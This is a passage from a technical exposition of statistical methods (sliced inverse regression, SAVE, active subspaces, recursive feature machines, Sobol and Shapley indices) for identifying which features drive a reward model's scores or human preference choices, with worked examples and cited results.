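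SIR misses any feature whose effect is symmetric. If the reward is −x₂², responses that are too short and responses that are too long get the same low scores, and their average length within a slice is ideal. Cook and Weisberg (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, a comment published under the same title as Li's paper, proposed a remedy called sliced average variance estimation (SAVE). It keeps steps 1, 2 and 5 but computes the covariance matrix V_h of the features within each slice, and replaces M with

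Σ_h p_h (I − V_h)².

The covariance matrix over the whole sample is I, so a direction gets a large eigenvalue if the features are unusually concentrated or spread out along it in some slices. Squaring prevents the two kinds of deviation from cancelling.

For the running example, r = x₁ − x₂², cutting the scores into thirds gives these values in a very large sample:

| Slice | Mean of x₁ | Mean of x₂ | Variance of x₁ | Variance of x₂ |
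|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −0.70 | 0 | 0.89 | 2.14 |
| Middle third | −0.18 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Highest third | 0.88 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The eight irrelevant features have mean 0 and variance 1 in every slice. SIR's matrix therefore has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 0.43, for accuracy (x₁), and SIR misses length (x₂) just as linear regression did. SAVE's matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues, 0.66 for length and 0.24 for accuracy, so SAVE recovers the whole relevant subspace.

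Cook and Weisberg compared the methods on a reward-like function of two normal inputs, y = (μ + u)², where u is the sum of the inputs divided by √2. The function is symmetric at μ = 0 and becomes nearly linear as μ grows. For each value of μ, they drew one sample of 120 points and measured the angle between the estimated direction and the true one, with 90 degrees being the worst possible.

| μ | SIR (degrees) | SAVE (degrees) |
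|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 13.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Even a slight asymmetry was enough for SIR to find roughly the right direction, though this test was easy, with no noise and only two inputs. On 54 real measurements of dye yield under combinations of three factors, SIR showed no clear relationship, while SAVE found a quadratic trend along a direction that agreed with a conventional analysis.

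A reward model's raw scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so slicing them across prompts would partly sort responses by topic. One way to avoid this is to sample several responses per prompt and subtract the prompt's average from both the scores and the features.

### The two conditions on the inputs

Both methods make assumptions about the inputs instead of the reward. Let P be the projection onto the relevant subspace, in standardised coordinates. As Li and Zhu (2007), in *Asymptotics for Sliced Average Variance Estimation*, state them, the conditions are

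E[x | Px] = Px (linearity), and Cov(x | Px) = I − P (constant variance).

SIR needs only the first condition, linearity, while SAVE needs both. The output depends on x only through Px, so the mean of x in a slice equals the mean of E[x | Px] in that slice. If linearity holds, so that E[x | Px] = Px, this mean lies in the relevant subspace. Without linearity, the slice means can also shift along directions that don't affect the output.

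Gaussian inputs satisfy both conditions. Once they are standardised, the part of x inside the relevant subspace is independent of the part orthogonal to it, so knowing the first part changes neither the mean nor the variance of the second.

Other elliptical distributions, those that look the same in every direction after standardising, satisfy linearity but not constant variance. Suppose x is spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d. If one coordinate equals 2, less length is left for the others, and their variance drops from 1 to (d − 4)/(d − 1). This is 0.67 with ten features and 0.999 with 4,096. The normalisation step in Llama-based reward models puts vectors on such a sphere before it applies its fixed weights, so normalisation alone should do little harm to SAVE. Real hidden states are unlikely to cover the sphere evenly, which is a bigger concern.

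Cook and Weisberg give an example of what happens when linearity fails. Let a be a standard normal input and let b = a² plus noise with variance v. If the output is a, only one direction matters. But b rises at both ends of the range of a, so the slice means follow a parabola, and SIR's matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 for a and 2/(2 + v) for b. When the noise is small, SIR finds two almost equally strong directions. Adding squared length to the inputs, which made linear regression work in the running example, creates this situation with v = 0.

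SIR can also give the right answer by luck. If the output is b instead and v = 0, the slice means of a are zero and SIR correctly finds b alone. The condition has to hold only for the relevant directions, but the analyst doesn't know which those are.

### Why text features may break them

Many text attributes are yes-or-no labels, counts or ratings on a short scale, none of which is normally distributed. A sparse autoencoder's features are zero for most responses. Hidden states may form clusters, such as one for refusals and one for ordinary answers. If refusals are also shorter and more apologetic, the average level of apology will change abruptly, not linearly, along the direction that separates the clusters. SIR could then include apology among the relevant directions even though it doesn't affect the reward.

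*Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) argues that linearity should hold approximately most of the time, because projections of high-dimensional data onto a few directions tend to be close to normal. But this argument is about typical directions, and the relevant directions of a reward model may not be typical. Reward training pushes preferred and rejected responses apart, which can easily produce clusters along the direction the analyst wants to find.

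No one seems to have published an application of SIR or SAVE to a language reward model or to pairwise human preferences, so we don't know how badly text breaks the conditions in practice. The closest work is *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (Glaws, Constantine and Cook, 2017), which applies both methods to computer simulations, which are deterministic functions like reward models. It tests the methods on two quadratic functions of ten variables and on a physical model with five inputs.

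They found that inputs spread evenly over a box, which are not elliptical, can produce nonzero eigenvalues for directions that don't matter. They also showed that a direction can matter even if both methods give it a small or zero eigenvalue, because its effect need not change the mean or the variance within any slice.

Someone studying a simulation can avoid the first problem by choosing normally distributed inputs. This also works on a reward model if the inputs are vectors, such as all the hidden states at a middle layer. But randomly generated states may be unlike those that real text produces, so we might learn little from them about how the model scores actual responses. For real text, a sensible check is to plot the other features against the estimated directions and look for curves.

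### When a linear fit finds the right direction anyway

If the reward depends on just one direction, ordinary linear regression can recover it even when the reward is not linear. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, credit this result to Brillinger's work of 1977 and 1982. Suppose y = f(β'x), with standardised inputs and β of length 1. The least-squares coefficients are then the average of xy. Write t for β'x. Under the linearity condition, the average of x given t is tβ, so the coefficients are

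E[xy] = E[t f(t)] β.

The fitted vector points along β, and only its length depends on f. With normal inputs, f(t) = t³ gives 3β and f(t) = e^t gives about 1.65β.

*Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) extends the result to many other regressions, including logistic regression. The extension requires a convex loss whose average has a proper minimum, and inputs that again satisfy the linearity condition. The argument also applies to pairs of responses. If the reward is an increasing function of β'x and the features are normally distributed, a logistic regression of choices on feature differences gives coefficients proportional to β, even though the true choice probability doesn't depend only on those differences.

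The result fails if E[t f(t)] is zero, as it is for f(t) = t² and any other symmetric function. When several directions matter, the regression still returns only one vector. That vector lies in the relevant subspace, but the regression does not recover the other directions, such as length in the running example.

It can also fail when the inputs break the linearity condition. Suppose the reward is e^t, where t is a standard normal measure of length, and the analyst includes both t and t² as inputs. After standardising, the coefficients are 1.65 for t and 1.17 for t², so the fitted direction is 35 degrees away from the true one. More data would not reduce this error. Duan and Li derive a bound on its size.

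### What pairwise choices hide

If people rate each response with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, there are only two slices. Since the features average to zero overall, the two slice means must point in opposite directions, so SIR can find at most one direction. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification* (2018) extends this limit to all slice-based methods, including SAVE. That seems too strong, because SAVE uses the covariance within each slice, and two covariance matrices can differ along many directions.

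A two-way label can still lose information that a score would contain. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* (Glaws, Constantine and Cook, 2018) describes an output that is normal with mean zero and a spread that depends on the inputs. If we record only whether the output is negative, both labels are equally likely for every input, so the labels contain no information about the relevant directions.

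Comparisons between two responses cause a further problem if the analyst works with response differences. Let δ be the features of A minus those of B, standardised so that the average of δδ' is I, and let m be the average of δ when the rater chooses A. Which response we call A is arbitrary, so the average when the rater chooses B is −m. As with PCA, swapping the responses leaves δδ' unchanged, so its average is I in both slices. Each slice therefore has the covariance matrix

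V = I − mm',

and SAVE's matrix is (mm')², whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is m. The covariances add nothing to the mean difference, and SAVE finds one direction at most. In the running example that direction is accuracy.

Subtracting one response's features from the other's hides how far each response is from the ideal length, but keeping the two sets of features separate preserves that information.

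Take a rater who always picks the response with the smaller x₂². The squares of two independent standard normal values add up to 2 on average. The gap between them is the absolute value of (x_A − x_B)(x_A + x_B), where x_A and x_B are the two lengths. These two factors are independent, each with variance 2 and an average absolute value of 2/√π, so the average gap is 4/π. The variance of x₂ is therefore

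1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36 among chosen responses, and 1 + 2/π ≈ 1.64 among rejected ones.

Length completely determines this rater's choices, but the chosen and rejected responses both have a mean length of zero, so the mean difference shows no effect. The variance of the chosen length minus the rejected length is 0.36 + 1.64 = 2, the same as for two responses picked at random, so this variance shows no effect either.

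### Comparing the second moments of chosen and rejected responses

The remedy is to keep the two responses separate:

1. Pool all the responses, chosen and rejected, and standardise their features.
2. Compute m, the mean of the chosen responses minus the mean of the rejected ones.
3. Compute D, the average of xx' over the chosen responses minus its average over the rejected ones.
4. Keep m together with the eigenvectors of D whose eigenvalues are clearly different from zero.

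A negative eigenvalue means that raters prefer responses near the average along its eigenvector, and a positive one means that they prefer extremes. For the rater who judges only by x₂², D has one nonzero eigenvalue, −1.27 (0.36 − 1.64, subtracted before rounding), and its eigenvector points along length.

If a Bradley–Terry rater instead uses the full reward, x₁ − x₂², the values are approximately:

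| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of accuracy, x₁ | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Mean of length, x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Average square of x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Average square of x₂ | 0.57 | 1.43 |

Here m recovers only accuracy, and D recovers only length. An analyst who looked only at D would conclude that accuracy is irrelevant.

The comparison requires the same two conditions as SAVE, and they must hold jointly for the features of both responses. This is harder to satisfy when the responses answer the same prompt, because their features are then correlated, but a topic they share contributes to both averages and largely cancels. One could also concatenate the two feature vectors and apply SAVE to the result, which uses the same information but doubles the number of inputs.

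An analyst can recover some of the information lost in subtraction by asking raters how strongly they prefer a response. For a rater who cares only about squared length, x₂², the reward gap is the difference in length times the sum of the lengths, so large gaps tend to come with large differences in length. Differences in length will therefore be more spread out among pairs marked "much better" than among pairs marked "slightly better". This shows that length matters, but not which length raters prefer. With a reward model, the analyst can slice by the exact gap.

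### How many directions to keep, and how much data that takes

No eigenvalue is exactly zero in a finite sample, so the analyst has to decide which ones are larger than chance would produce. Li proposed a chi-squared test that assumes normal inputs. Cook and Weisberg suspected that it would be unreliable for other inputs and suggested a permutation test, in which the analyst shuffles the scores among the responses, repeats the analysis 19, 49 or 99 times, and counts how often the original eigenvalues exceed the shuffled ones. For pairs, the analyst can do the equivalent by swapping the chosen and rejected labels at random in each pair and recomputing D.

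SIR needs much less data than SAVE because it estimates d means per slice, while SAVE estimates a full covariance matrix with d(d + 1)/2 separate entries. With 4,096 coordinates, SAVE estimates about 8.4 million entries per slice. In the running example, with 300 responses in three slices, sampling error adds about 0.007 to each diagonal entry of SIR's matrix, where the true value for accuracy is 0.43. It adds about (d + 1)/100 = 0.11 to the diagonal entry for an irrelevant feature in SAVE's matrix, where the true value for accuracy is 0.24.

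This error depends on the number of responses per slice, so cutting a larger sample into more slices of the same size doesn't reduce it. Li and Zhu prove more generally that SAVE doesn't converge if the slice size stays fixed, while SIR converges at the usual rate even with two responses per slice. Choices take only a few values, so their slices grow with the sample and SAVE converges at the usual rate too. Glaws and colleagues repeat Cook's advice to try both methods.

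The second-moment comparison has similar needs. With n pairs and independent normal features, sampling error alone produces eigenvalues of D up to about √(8d/n). The eigenvalue for length in the Bradley–Terry example is −0.86, so it stands out once there are roughly 11 pairs per feature:

| Inputs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 named attributes | 110 |
| Embedding with 1,536 coordinates | 17,000 |
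| Hidden state with 4,096 coordinates | 44,000 |

Weaker preferences require more pairs, and halving the eigenvalue quadruples the number required. Large public datasets such as hh-rlhf, which has 160,800 pairs, are big enough for embeddings if the preference is reasonably strong. The 60 answers that Zhou and Biyik collect per task are too few even for ten attributes. A reward model can score as many responses as the analyst can generate, so for reward models the conditions on the inputs are likely to be a bigger obstacle than sample size.

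When features outnumber responses, the analyst can assume that only a few features matter. *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2018) adds a penalty that sets most weights to zero. It shows that, with d features and n responses, the error in each entry of the matrices the method uses is at most of order √(log d / n). For the same number of responses, going from 10 features to 4,096 would only about double this bound. Assuming that few features matter is reasonable for named attributes, but hidden-state coordinates have no special meaning, so there is little reason to expect a relevant direction to involve only a few of them.

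*Bayesian inverse regression for dimension reduction with small datasets* (Cai, Lin and Li, 2019) avoids slicing by fitting a Gaussian process, a flexible model of the output, and using it to estimate the average input at each output value. Cai, Lin and Li designed the method for fewer than 100 inputs and at most a few hundred observations, which is about the size of a study in which people score responses on named attributes.

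## Measuring sensitivity with gradients and variance shares

Inverse regression needs only inputs and outputs, but it relies on conditions that text features may not meet. With an open-weight reward model, an analyst can avoid those conditions by computing the gradient, which is the slope of the score along each input coordinate. Gradients from many responses reveal the relevant subspace. When the inputs are named features, the analyst can also measure how much of the variance in scores comes from each feature, without using gradients.

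### The gradient matrix

The active subspace method looks for directions that the gradients at many inputs have in common. Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, describe these steps:

1. Sample inputs x from the distribution of interest.
2. Compute the gradient ∇r(x) at each one.
3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, which gives a matrix of products of slopes, and average these matrices: C = E[∇r(x)∇r(x)'].
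4. Compute the eigenvectors w₁, w₂, … of C and their eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …
5. Keep the first k eigenvectors, choosing k at the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues.

The eigenvectors that remain span the active subspace. Each eigenvalue is the average squared slope of the reward along its eigenvector, so it is zero only if the reward never changes in that direction over the sampled inputs.

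In the running example, r = x₁ − x₂², the gradient is (1, −2x₂, 0, …, 0). The average squared slope is 1 for accuracy (x₁) and 4 for length (x₂), and the average product of the two slopes is zero. C therefore has eigenvalue 4 for length, 1 for accuracy and 0 for the other eight features. Linear regression and sliced inverse regression both missed length because its effects on short and long responses cancelled. This method squares the slopes before averaging, so the effects don't cancel.

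The method also needs little data when the gradients are exact. In the running example, the gradients at two responses of different lengths span the relevant plane. Estimating the eigenvalues takes more responses. With 100, the standard error of the eigenvalue for length is about 0.57.

No linearity condition is necessary because of the chain rule. If r(x) = g(W'x), the gradient is W∇g(W'x), a combination of the columns of W at every x, so an irrelevant direction can't enter the average, however the inputs are distributed. The result is still a linear subspace, though. Constantine and Diaz give the example of ‖x‖², which depends only on the distance from the origin. The eigenvalues are all equal, so no direction can be discarded.

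The largest-gap rule can give the wrong dimension. In the running example, the gap between 4 and 1 is larger than the gap between 1 and 0, so the rule keeps length and drops accuracy. The rule comes from a bound on the distance between the estimated and true subspaces,

distance ≤ 4λ₁δ / (λ_k − λ_{k+1}),

where δ is the relative error allowed in the eigenvalues. A large gap means that the analyst can estimate the subspace accurately, but the directions outside it may still matter. Constantine and Diaz plot eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale, where the drop from 1 to 0 looks much larger than the drop from 4 to 1, and an analyst reading such a plot would keep both directions. It seems safer to look at the size of the discarded eigenvalues as well as at the gaps.

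### How much the discarded directions can matter

Suppose the analyst keeps k directions and predicts each reward by g, the average reward among inputs with the same values along those directions. The error then satisfies

E[(r − g)²] ≤ c(λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d),

where c is a Poincaré constant, a number that depends on how the inputs are distributed. Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth (2020), in *Generalized bounds for active subspaces*, give c = 1 for independent standard normal inputs. For other normal inputs, c is the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix.

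If we keep only length in the running example, the actual error is the variance of accuracy, which is 1, and the bound is also 1. If we keep only accuracy, the bound is 4 but the actual error is 2.

The bound can be much too large if the reward has small, rapid ripples. Suppose the reward also contained the term 0.1·sin(20x₃). This term has a variance of only 0.005, but its average squared slope is 2, so politeness (x₃) would rank above accuracy.

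The bound is informative in other cases. The normalisation step in Llama-based reward models makes the score depend on all 4,096 coordinates of the state before it. If those states were standard normal and the combined weight vector had length 1, the leading eigenvalue would be about 1 and the other 4,095 would add up to about 1/4,096. One direction would then account for all but about 0.02% of the variance in scores.

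For some input distributions, no finite c exists. Teixeira Parente and colleagues show that c must hold for the distribution of the discarded coordinates given the kept ones, and that this can fail even for independent, exponentially distributed features. Suppose the analyst keeps the sum of two such features. For a given sum, their difference can lie anywhere in an interval that gets longer as the sum grows, and c grows with the square of the interval's length. Because the sum has no upper limit, c has none either. For such cases, Teixeira Parente and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which uses the sum of the discarded eigenvalues raised to a power below 1. The constant in this bound gets larger as the power approaches 1. Word counts and numbers of list items often have long tails like these, so taking their logarithms before the analysis is sensible.

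### Different subspaces for different prompts

A single gradient matrix averages over all prompts. If the reward equals safety for half the prompts and correctness for the other half, the matrix has two eigenvalues of 0.5, even though only one direction matters for any given prompt.

Romor, Tezzele and Rozza (2022), in *A local approach to parameter space reduction for regression and classification tasks*, propose dividing the inputs into clusters and computing a separate active subspace for each. They measure the distance between inputs using the global active subspace, so that clusters differ in ways that affect the output. For a reward model, a natural alternative is to cluster the prompts, for example by topic.

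Splitting a cluster never increases the total of the discarded eigenvalues, but it can increase the prediction error. Romor and colleagues give a counterexample in which the function depends only on x₁ outside a narrow strip. Inside the strip, its values are tiny but oscillate rapidly along x₂. The gradients there point mostly along x₂, so the local analysis keeps x₂, although x₁ would predict slightly better. Romor and colleagues still find the discarded eigenvalues useful in practice for deciding where to split.

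Combining local results also requires care. The running example seems to have one relevant direction if every response is far too long and a different one if every response is near the ideal length, but the reward as a whole has two.

### Recursive feature machines

An analyst who has only inputs and outputs can fit a function to them and differentiate the fitted function. Recursive feature machines do this repeatedly, using the gradient matrix from each fit to improve the next. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) applies them to the hidden states of language models. The same researchers published a study of the method in *Science* in February 2026, according to MIT News.

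The fitted function predicts the output for a new input z from its similarity to each training input x, which is

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)'M(x − z)) / L),

where L controls how quickly similarity falls with distance and the matrix M determines which differences count. The method alternates two steps, starting with M equal to the identity matrix:

1. Fit the weights on the training inputs by kernel ridge regression.
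2. Replace M with the gradient matrix of the fitted function.

In the running example, two responses initially count as similar only if all ten features are close. If the first fit is reasonably good, the new M will have large entries for length and accuracy and small ones elsewhere. Two responses that differ only in politeness will then count as nearly identical, which makes the second fit easier.

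Beaglehole and colleagues trained these machines to detect concepts, such as hallucination and toxicity, from a model's hidden states. The table gives F1 scores for the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1.

| Task | Recursive feature machine | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers (HaluEval) | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
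| General hallucinations (HaluEval) | 0.669 | 0.617 | 0.244 |
| Hallucinations (FAVA) | 0.614 | 0.603 | 0.235 |
| Queries likely to cause hallucination | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.658 |
| Harmful content (AgentHarm) | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 |
| Toxicity (ToxicChat) | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 |
| Untruthful content (TruthGen) | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 |

The recursive feature machine did best on four of the seven tasks. Some of its leads were small, and the test set for queries likely to cause hallucination has only 50 items. Its lead was larger on AgentHarm with a 70-billion-parameter model, where it scored 0.850 and the better of the two linear probes scored 0.731.

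Beaglehole and colleagues emphasise that the best method on every hallucination dataset included a recursive feature machine, but so did half of the eight probing methods they compared, which weakens the evidence. Combining layers often mattered more than nonlinearity. On general hallucinations, combining layers raised linear regression's score from 0.617 to 0.711, while the best combination that used recursive feature machines reached 0.721. For many of these concepts, a linear rule on the hidden states seems to do nearly as well as a nonlinear one.

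In another experiment, Beaglehole and colleagues trained a recursive feature machine on a language model's hidden states, recorded as it read Amazon reviews of appliances, to predict the customers' one-to-five ratings. They then added the leading eigenvector to the hidden states at each layer while the model wrote new reviews. Varying the amount they added moved the average rating of the new reviews from very low to very high, through intermediate values. This shows that the eigenvector affects what the language model writes, but not which properties of an appliance or a review influence the customers.

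The direction that best detects a concept is also not necessarily the one that changes it. Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate this with two elongated clusters of points. A line can separate the clusters well, but moving a point at right angles to that line does not take it to its counterpart in the other cluster. They say it is an open question why detection directions so often work for steering.

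The gradient matrix doesn't determine the sign of its leading eigenvector, so researchers who use that eigenvector for steering must also choose a sign. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares recursive feature machines with four other ways to extract a concept direction, and uses a correlation to choose the sign.

### Gradients for human raters

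We can't differentiate a person's preferences directly, but we can differentiate a surrogate fitted to their choices, such as a recursive feature machine or a neural reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. We should differentiate the surrogate's reward rather than its predicted choice probability p. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the reward, and this factor is close to zero when a pair has an obvious winner, so such pairs would contribute little to the measured sensitivity.

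The surrogate must be able to represent the curves the analyst hopes to find. A linear surrogate has the same gradient β everywhere, so its gradient matrix is ββ', which has only one nonzero eigenvalue and gives no information beyond the regression coefficients.

A flexible surrogate can predict well and still have the wrong slopes. Suppose the raters follow the running example, but the surrogate has also learned the term 0.1·sin(20x₃) from random variation in their choices. This term adds 0.005 to the mean squared error, compared with a reward variance of 3, so almost no test of predictive accuracy would detect it. But the surrogate's gradient matrix would rank politeness above accuracy.

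Penalising complexity reduces such ripples but also flattens real curves. If the penalty shrinks the coefficient of x₂² from −1 to −0.5, the eigenvalue for length falls from 4 to 1, the same as for accuracy. The relevant subspace doesn't change, but an analyst who reads the eigenvalues as measures of importance would now conclude that length and accuracy matter equally.

Pooling raters can hide a direction altogether. If half the raters like formality and the other half dislike it equally, a surrogate fitted to all of them tends to have no slope along formality. Squaring the slopes doesn't help because the opposing preferences have already cancelled in the fit.

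One check is to refit the surrogate on random resamples of the raters and compare the resulting subspaces. This reveals directions that depend on a few people's answers, but not errors that every refit shares, such as those caused by a penalty or a missing feature.

### Small steps that no text can take

For a language reward model, the analyst must first decide what to differentiate the reward with respect to, because the number of token vectors varies between responses. One solution is to imagine adding the same vector to the hidden state at every token of some layer, as Beaglehole and colleagues do for steering, and take the gradient of the reward with respect to that vector. This gradient is the sum of the gradients at the individual tokens, and it has the same number of dimensions for every response.

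A gradient describes how the output would change if the hidden state moved slightly. But text changes in whole tokens, so there may be no text whose hidden state lies a small step away. The gradient may then describe how the network behaves on inputs it never receives.

Suppose that two features, x₄ and x₅, are equal in every real response, and the reward is

r = x₁ − x₂² + 5(x₄ − x₅).

The last term is zero for all real text, but the gradient matrix still has a leading eigenvalue of 51, along a direction that is almost entirely the difference x₄ − x₅. This difference is always zero for real responses, so their value along the direction depends only on accuracy. The subspace therefore still predicts the reward, but someone who interpreted the direction by its largest weights would misunderstand it.

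Multiplying each gradient by Σ^(1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of real inputs, removes this problem. It gives the slopes for standardised inputs and shrinks the slope in any direction along which real responses hardly vary. But it does not help when real inputs form separate clusters. A gradient at a refusal measures how the score changes with small changes to the refusal's hidden state, which may have little to do with how the score would change if the model answered the question.

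### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices measure how much of the variance in the reward comes from each feature. For feature xᵢ, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[r | xᵢ]) / Var(r),

the share of variance that xᵢ explains on its own. The total index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(r | all other features)] / Var(r),

the share that remains when we know every feature except xᵢ. If the features are independent, Tᵢ is at least as large as Sᵢ, and the difference between them is due to interactions.

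In the running example, accuracy contributes 1 and length 2 to the reward's variance of 3, so their first-order indices are 1/3 and 2/3. Their total indices are the same because the two features don't interact. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) gives the opposite case, the product x₁x₂. If the two features are independent with mean zero, each has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1, because all the variance comes from their interaction.

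An analyst can estimate a total index for independent features by scoring an input, replacing xᵢ with the value from another randomly chosen input, and scoring it again. Half the average squared change in score, divided by the variance of the scores, estimates the total index. With m features and M starting inputs, this takes M(1 + m) evaluations, or 11,000 for ten features and 1,000 inputs. The method works for yes-or-no features, which have no gradient, but it requires a function that accepts any combination of feature values. A language reward model accepts text, so an analyst studying named attributes usually needs a surrogate here too.

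Unlike the active subspace, Sobol indices depend on the choice of axes. When we rotated the axes of the running example by 45 degrees, the reward became a function of u and v that included their product. In those axes, each feature has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3, and their interaction accounts for a third of the variance. The function is the same, so describing the responses with different features may remove an interaction.

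The indices also depend on the sample. Halving the standard deviation of length in the running example would reduce length's share of the variance from 67% to 11%. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) describes a way to test this dependence without new evaluations. The method divides the inputs into regions, finds the region weights that change a total index the most, and recomputes the index with those weights.

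### Why slopes and variance shares weigh features differently

The diagonal entries of the gradient matrix are themselves a measure of sensitivity. Constantine and Diaz call them derivative-based global sensitivity measures and write them as

νᵢ = E[(∂r/∂xᵢ)²].

They also define activity scores, which translate an active subspace back into the original features. If wᵢⱼ is the weight of feature i in eigenvector j, the activity score with k eigenvectors is

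αᵢ(k) = λ₁wᵢ₁² + … + λ_k wᵢ_k².

Activity scores with all d eigenvectors equal the derivative-based measures, and with fewer eigenvectors they can only be smaller. The derivative-based measures also limit the total Sobol indices. For independent features,

Tᵢ ≤ cνᵢ / Var(r) ≤ c(αᵢ(k) + λ_{k+1}) / Var(r),

with c = 1 if the features are standard normal. For features that are uniform between −1 and 1, c should be 4/π². Constantine and Diaz print 1/(4π²), which is 16 times too small and fails even for r = x₁.

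| Running example | Accuracy, x₁ | Length, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative-based measure | 1 | 4 |
| Activity score, one eigenvector | 0 | 4 |
| Activity score, two eigenvectors | 1 | 4 |
| First-order and total Sobol index | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Upper bound on the total index | 1/3 | 4/3 |

Length is four times as important as accuracy by average squared slope, but only twice as important by variance. To see why, we can write the effect of a standard normal feature as a sum of uncorrelated polynomial terms of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. The average squared slope of a term of degree k is k times its variance. Accuracy has only a term of degree 1, so its average squared slope equals its variance. Length has only a term of degree 2, so its average squared slope is twice its variance. The ripple 0.1·sin(20x₃) has an average squared slope 400 times its variance, so it can outrank accuracy by slope even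 though its variance is negligible.

A small derivative-based measure is therefore good evidence that a feature contributes little variance, but a large one does not show that the feature contributes much. A small estimate can still mislead when the sample misses a narrow range where the reward changes steeply. Suppose the reward rises by 1 as a standard normal feature x goes from 1 to 1.01 and is flat everywhere else. Only about 0.24% of responses fall in that range, so a sample of 100 has a 79% chance of missing it and giving an estimate of zero. A reward model with a sharp threshold between acceptable and unacceptable content might behave like this. A Sobol index would detect the effect easily because about 16% of responses lie above the threshold.

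Constantine and Diaz tested the measures on two engineering models and report that the rankings were consistent. In their seven-input piston model, the piston's surface area ranks first and the initial gas volume second by every measure, but the order of the next two inputs depends on the measure. The spring coefficient has a higher total Sobol index than the piston's weight (0.067 versus 0.051) but a lower activity score (0.0007 versus 0.0018). The activity scores use only the first eigenvector, and the derivative-based measures agree with the Sobol indices, so the reversal comes from the omitted eigenvectors.

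Variance shares are better than slopes for explaining why scores differ across a set of responses, but slopes are more useful for predicting how a small change to a response will affect its score.

### Correlated features and Shapley effects

When features are correlated, their contributions to the variance overlap and no longer sum to the total. Suppose again that the reward equals accuracy, politeness has no effect, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. Politeness alone predicts 36% of the variance in the reward, so its first-order index is 0.36. Accuracy has a first-order index of 1, but its total index is only 0.64, because politeness already predicts the other 36% of the variance. The total index is now smaller than the first-order index, and their difference no longer measures interaction.

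Bénesse and colleagues call the influence of politeness in such a case a "bouncing" contribution, since it reaches the output only through another feature. They use four indices per feature, a first-order and a total index that include the effects of correlation and another pair that exclude them:

| | Accuracy | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Including correlation, first-order and total | 1 | 0.36 |
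| Excluding correlation, first-order and total | 0.64 | 0 |

The zero is correct, because the reward does not use politeness. But accuracy gets only 0.64, and this figure would approach zero as the correlation approached 1. Hart and Gremaud interpret the total index as the relative squared error of the best prediction made without the feature, and this interpretation also holds for correlated inputs. Two nearly identical features can therefore both have a total index near zero, even if the reward depends entirely on one of them, because the reward can be predicted almost as well from either one.

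Shapley effects, which Hart and Gremaud mention as an alternative, divide the variance into shares that always add up to 1. If we learn a response's features one at a time, each adds some amount to the variance explained. A feature's Shapley effect is the average amount it adds over all possible orders. Accuracy adds 1 if we learn it first and 0.64 if we learn it second, so its Shapley effect is 0.82. Politeness adds 0.36 if we learn it first and 0 if we learn it second, so its Shapley effect is 0.18. If two independent features matter only through their product, each gets 1/2.

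This is a reasonable way to divide up variance, but it assigns 18% to politeness even though the reward doesn't depend on politeness. Computing Shapley effects exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the variance explained by every subset of features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and the 19 attributes in ArmoRM have 524,288. Averaging over a random sample of feature orders reduces the computation.

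Gradients separate these two features more cleanly if the analyst has the reward function itself. The slope of the reward along politeness is zero, however strongly politeness correlates with accuracy. With human choices, the analyst has only a surrogate fitted to those choices, and correlation between the features in the data makes it hard to identify which one is responsible.

### Sobol indices for votes on heat and cold

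Researchers have applied Sobol indices to human ratings outside the study of language models. In *From Heat Stress to Perception*, Hammoud, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,028 votes from people in five European countries, who rated how hot or cold they felt outdoors on a scale from −2 to +2. The inputs were air temperature, humidity, wind speed and radiant temperature, which measures heat radiated by the surroundings. They fitted polynomials to the votes and calculated Sobol indices from the squared coefficients. They did the same for three standard formulas that estimate physical heat stress.

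Air and radiant temperature explained most of the variance in the formulas on their own, with negligible interactions, whereas interactions dominated in the votes. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that people's sensations depend mainly on combinations of weather conditions. This is physically plausible, since humidity, temperature and wind together affect how well sweat cools the body.

But the indices are weak evidence for the conclusion. The polynomials reproduced the heat-stress formulas with an error of about 0.5%, whereas the best degree-11 polynomial for the full set of votes put only 54% of them in the right category. Sobol indices calculated from a surrogate are shares of the surrogate's variance, so they add up to the whole even if the surrogate explains little of how people voted, and they include any noise it has fitted.

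That random variation would mostly look like interaction. Hammoud and colleagues also fitted polynomials of degree 9 to the votes from four individual cities. Such a polynomial has 714 terms besides the constant:

| Combination of inputs | Number of terms | Share of variance if spread evenly over terms |
|---|---|---|
| Each single input | 9 | 1% |
| Each pair | 36 | 5% |
| Each group of three | 84 | 12% |
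| All four | 126 | 18% |

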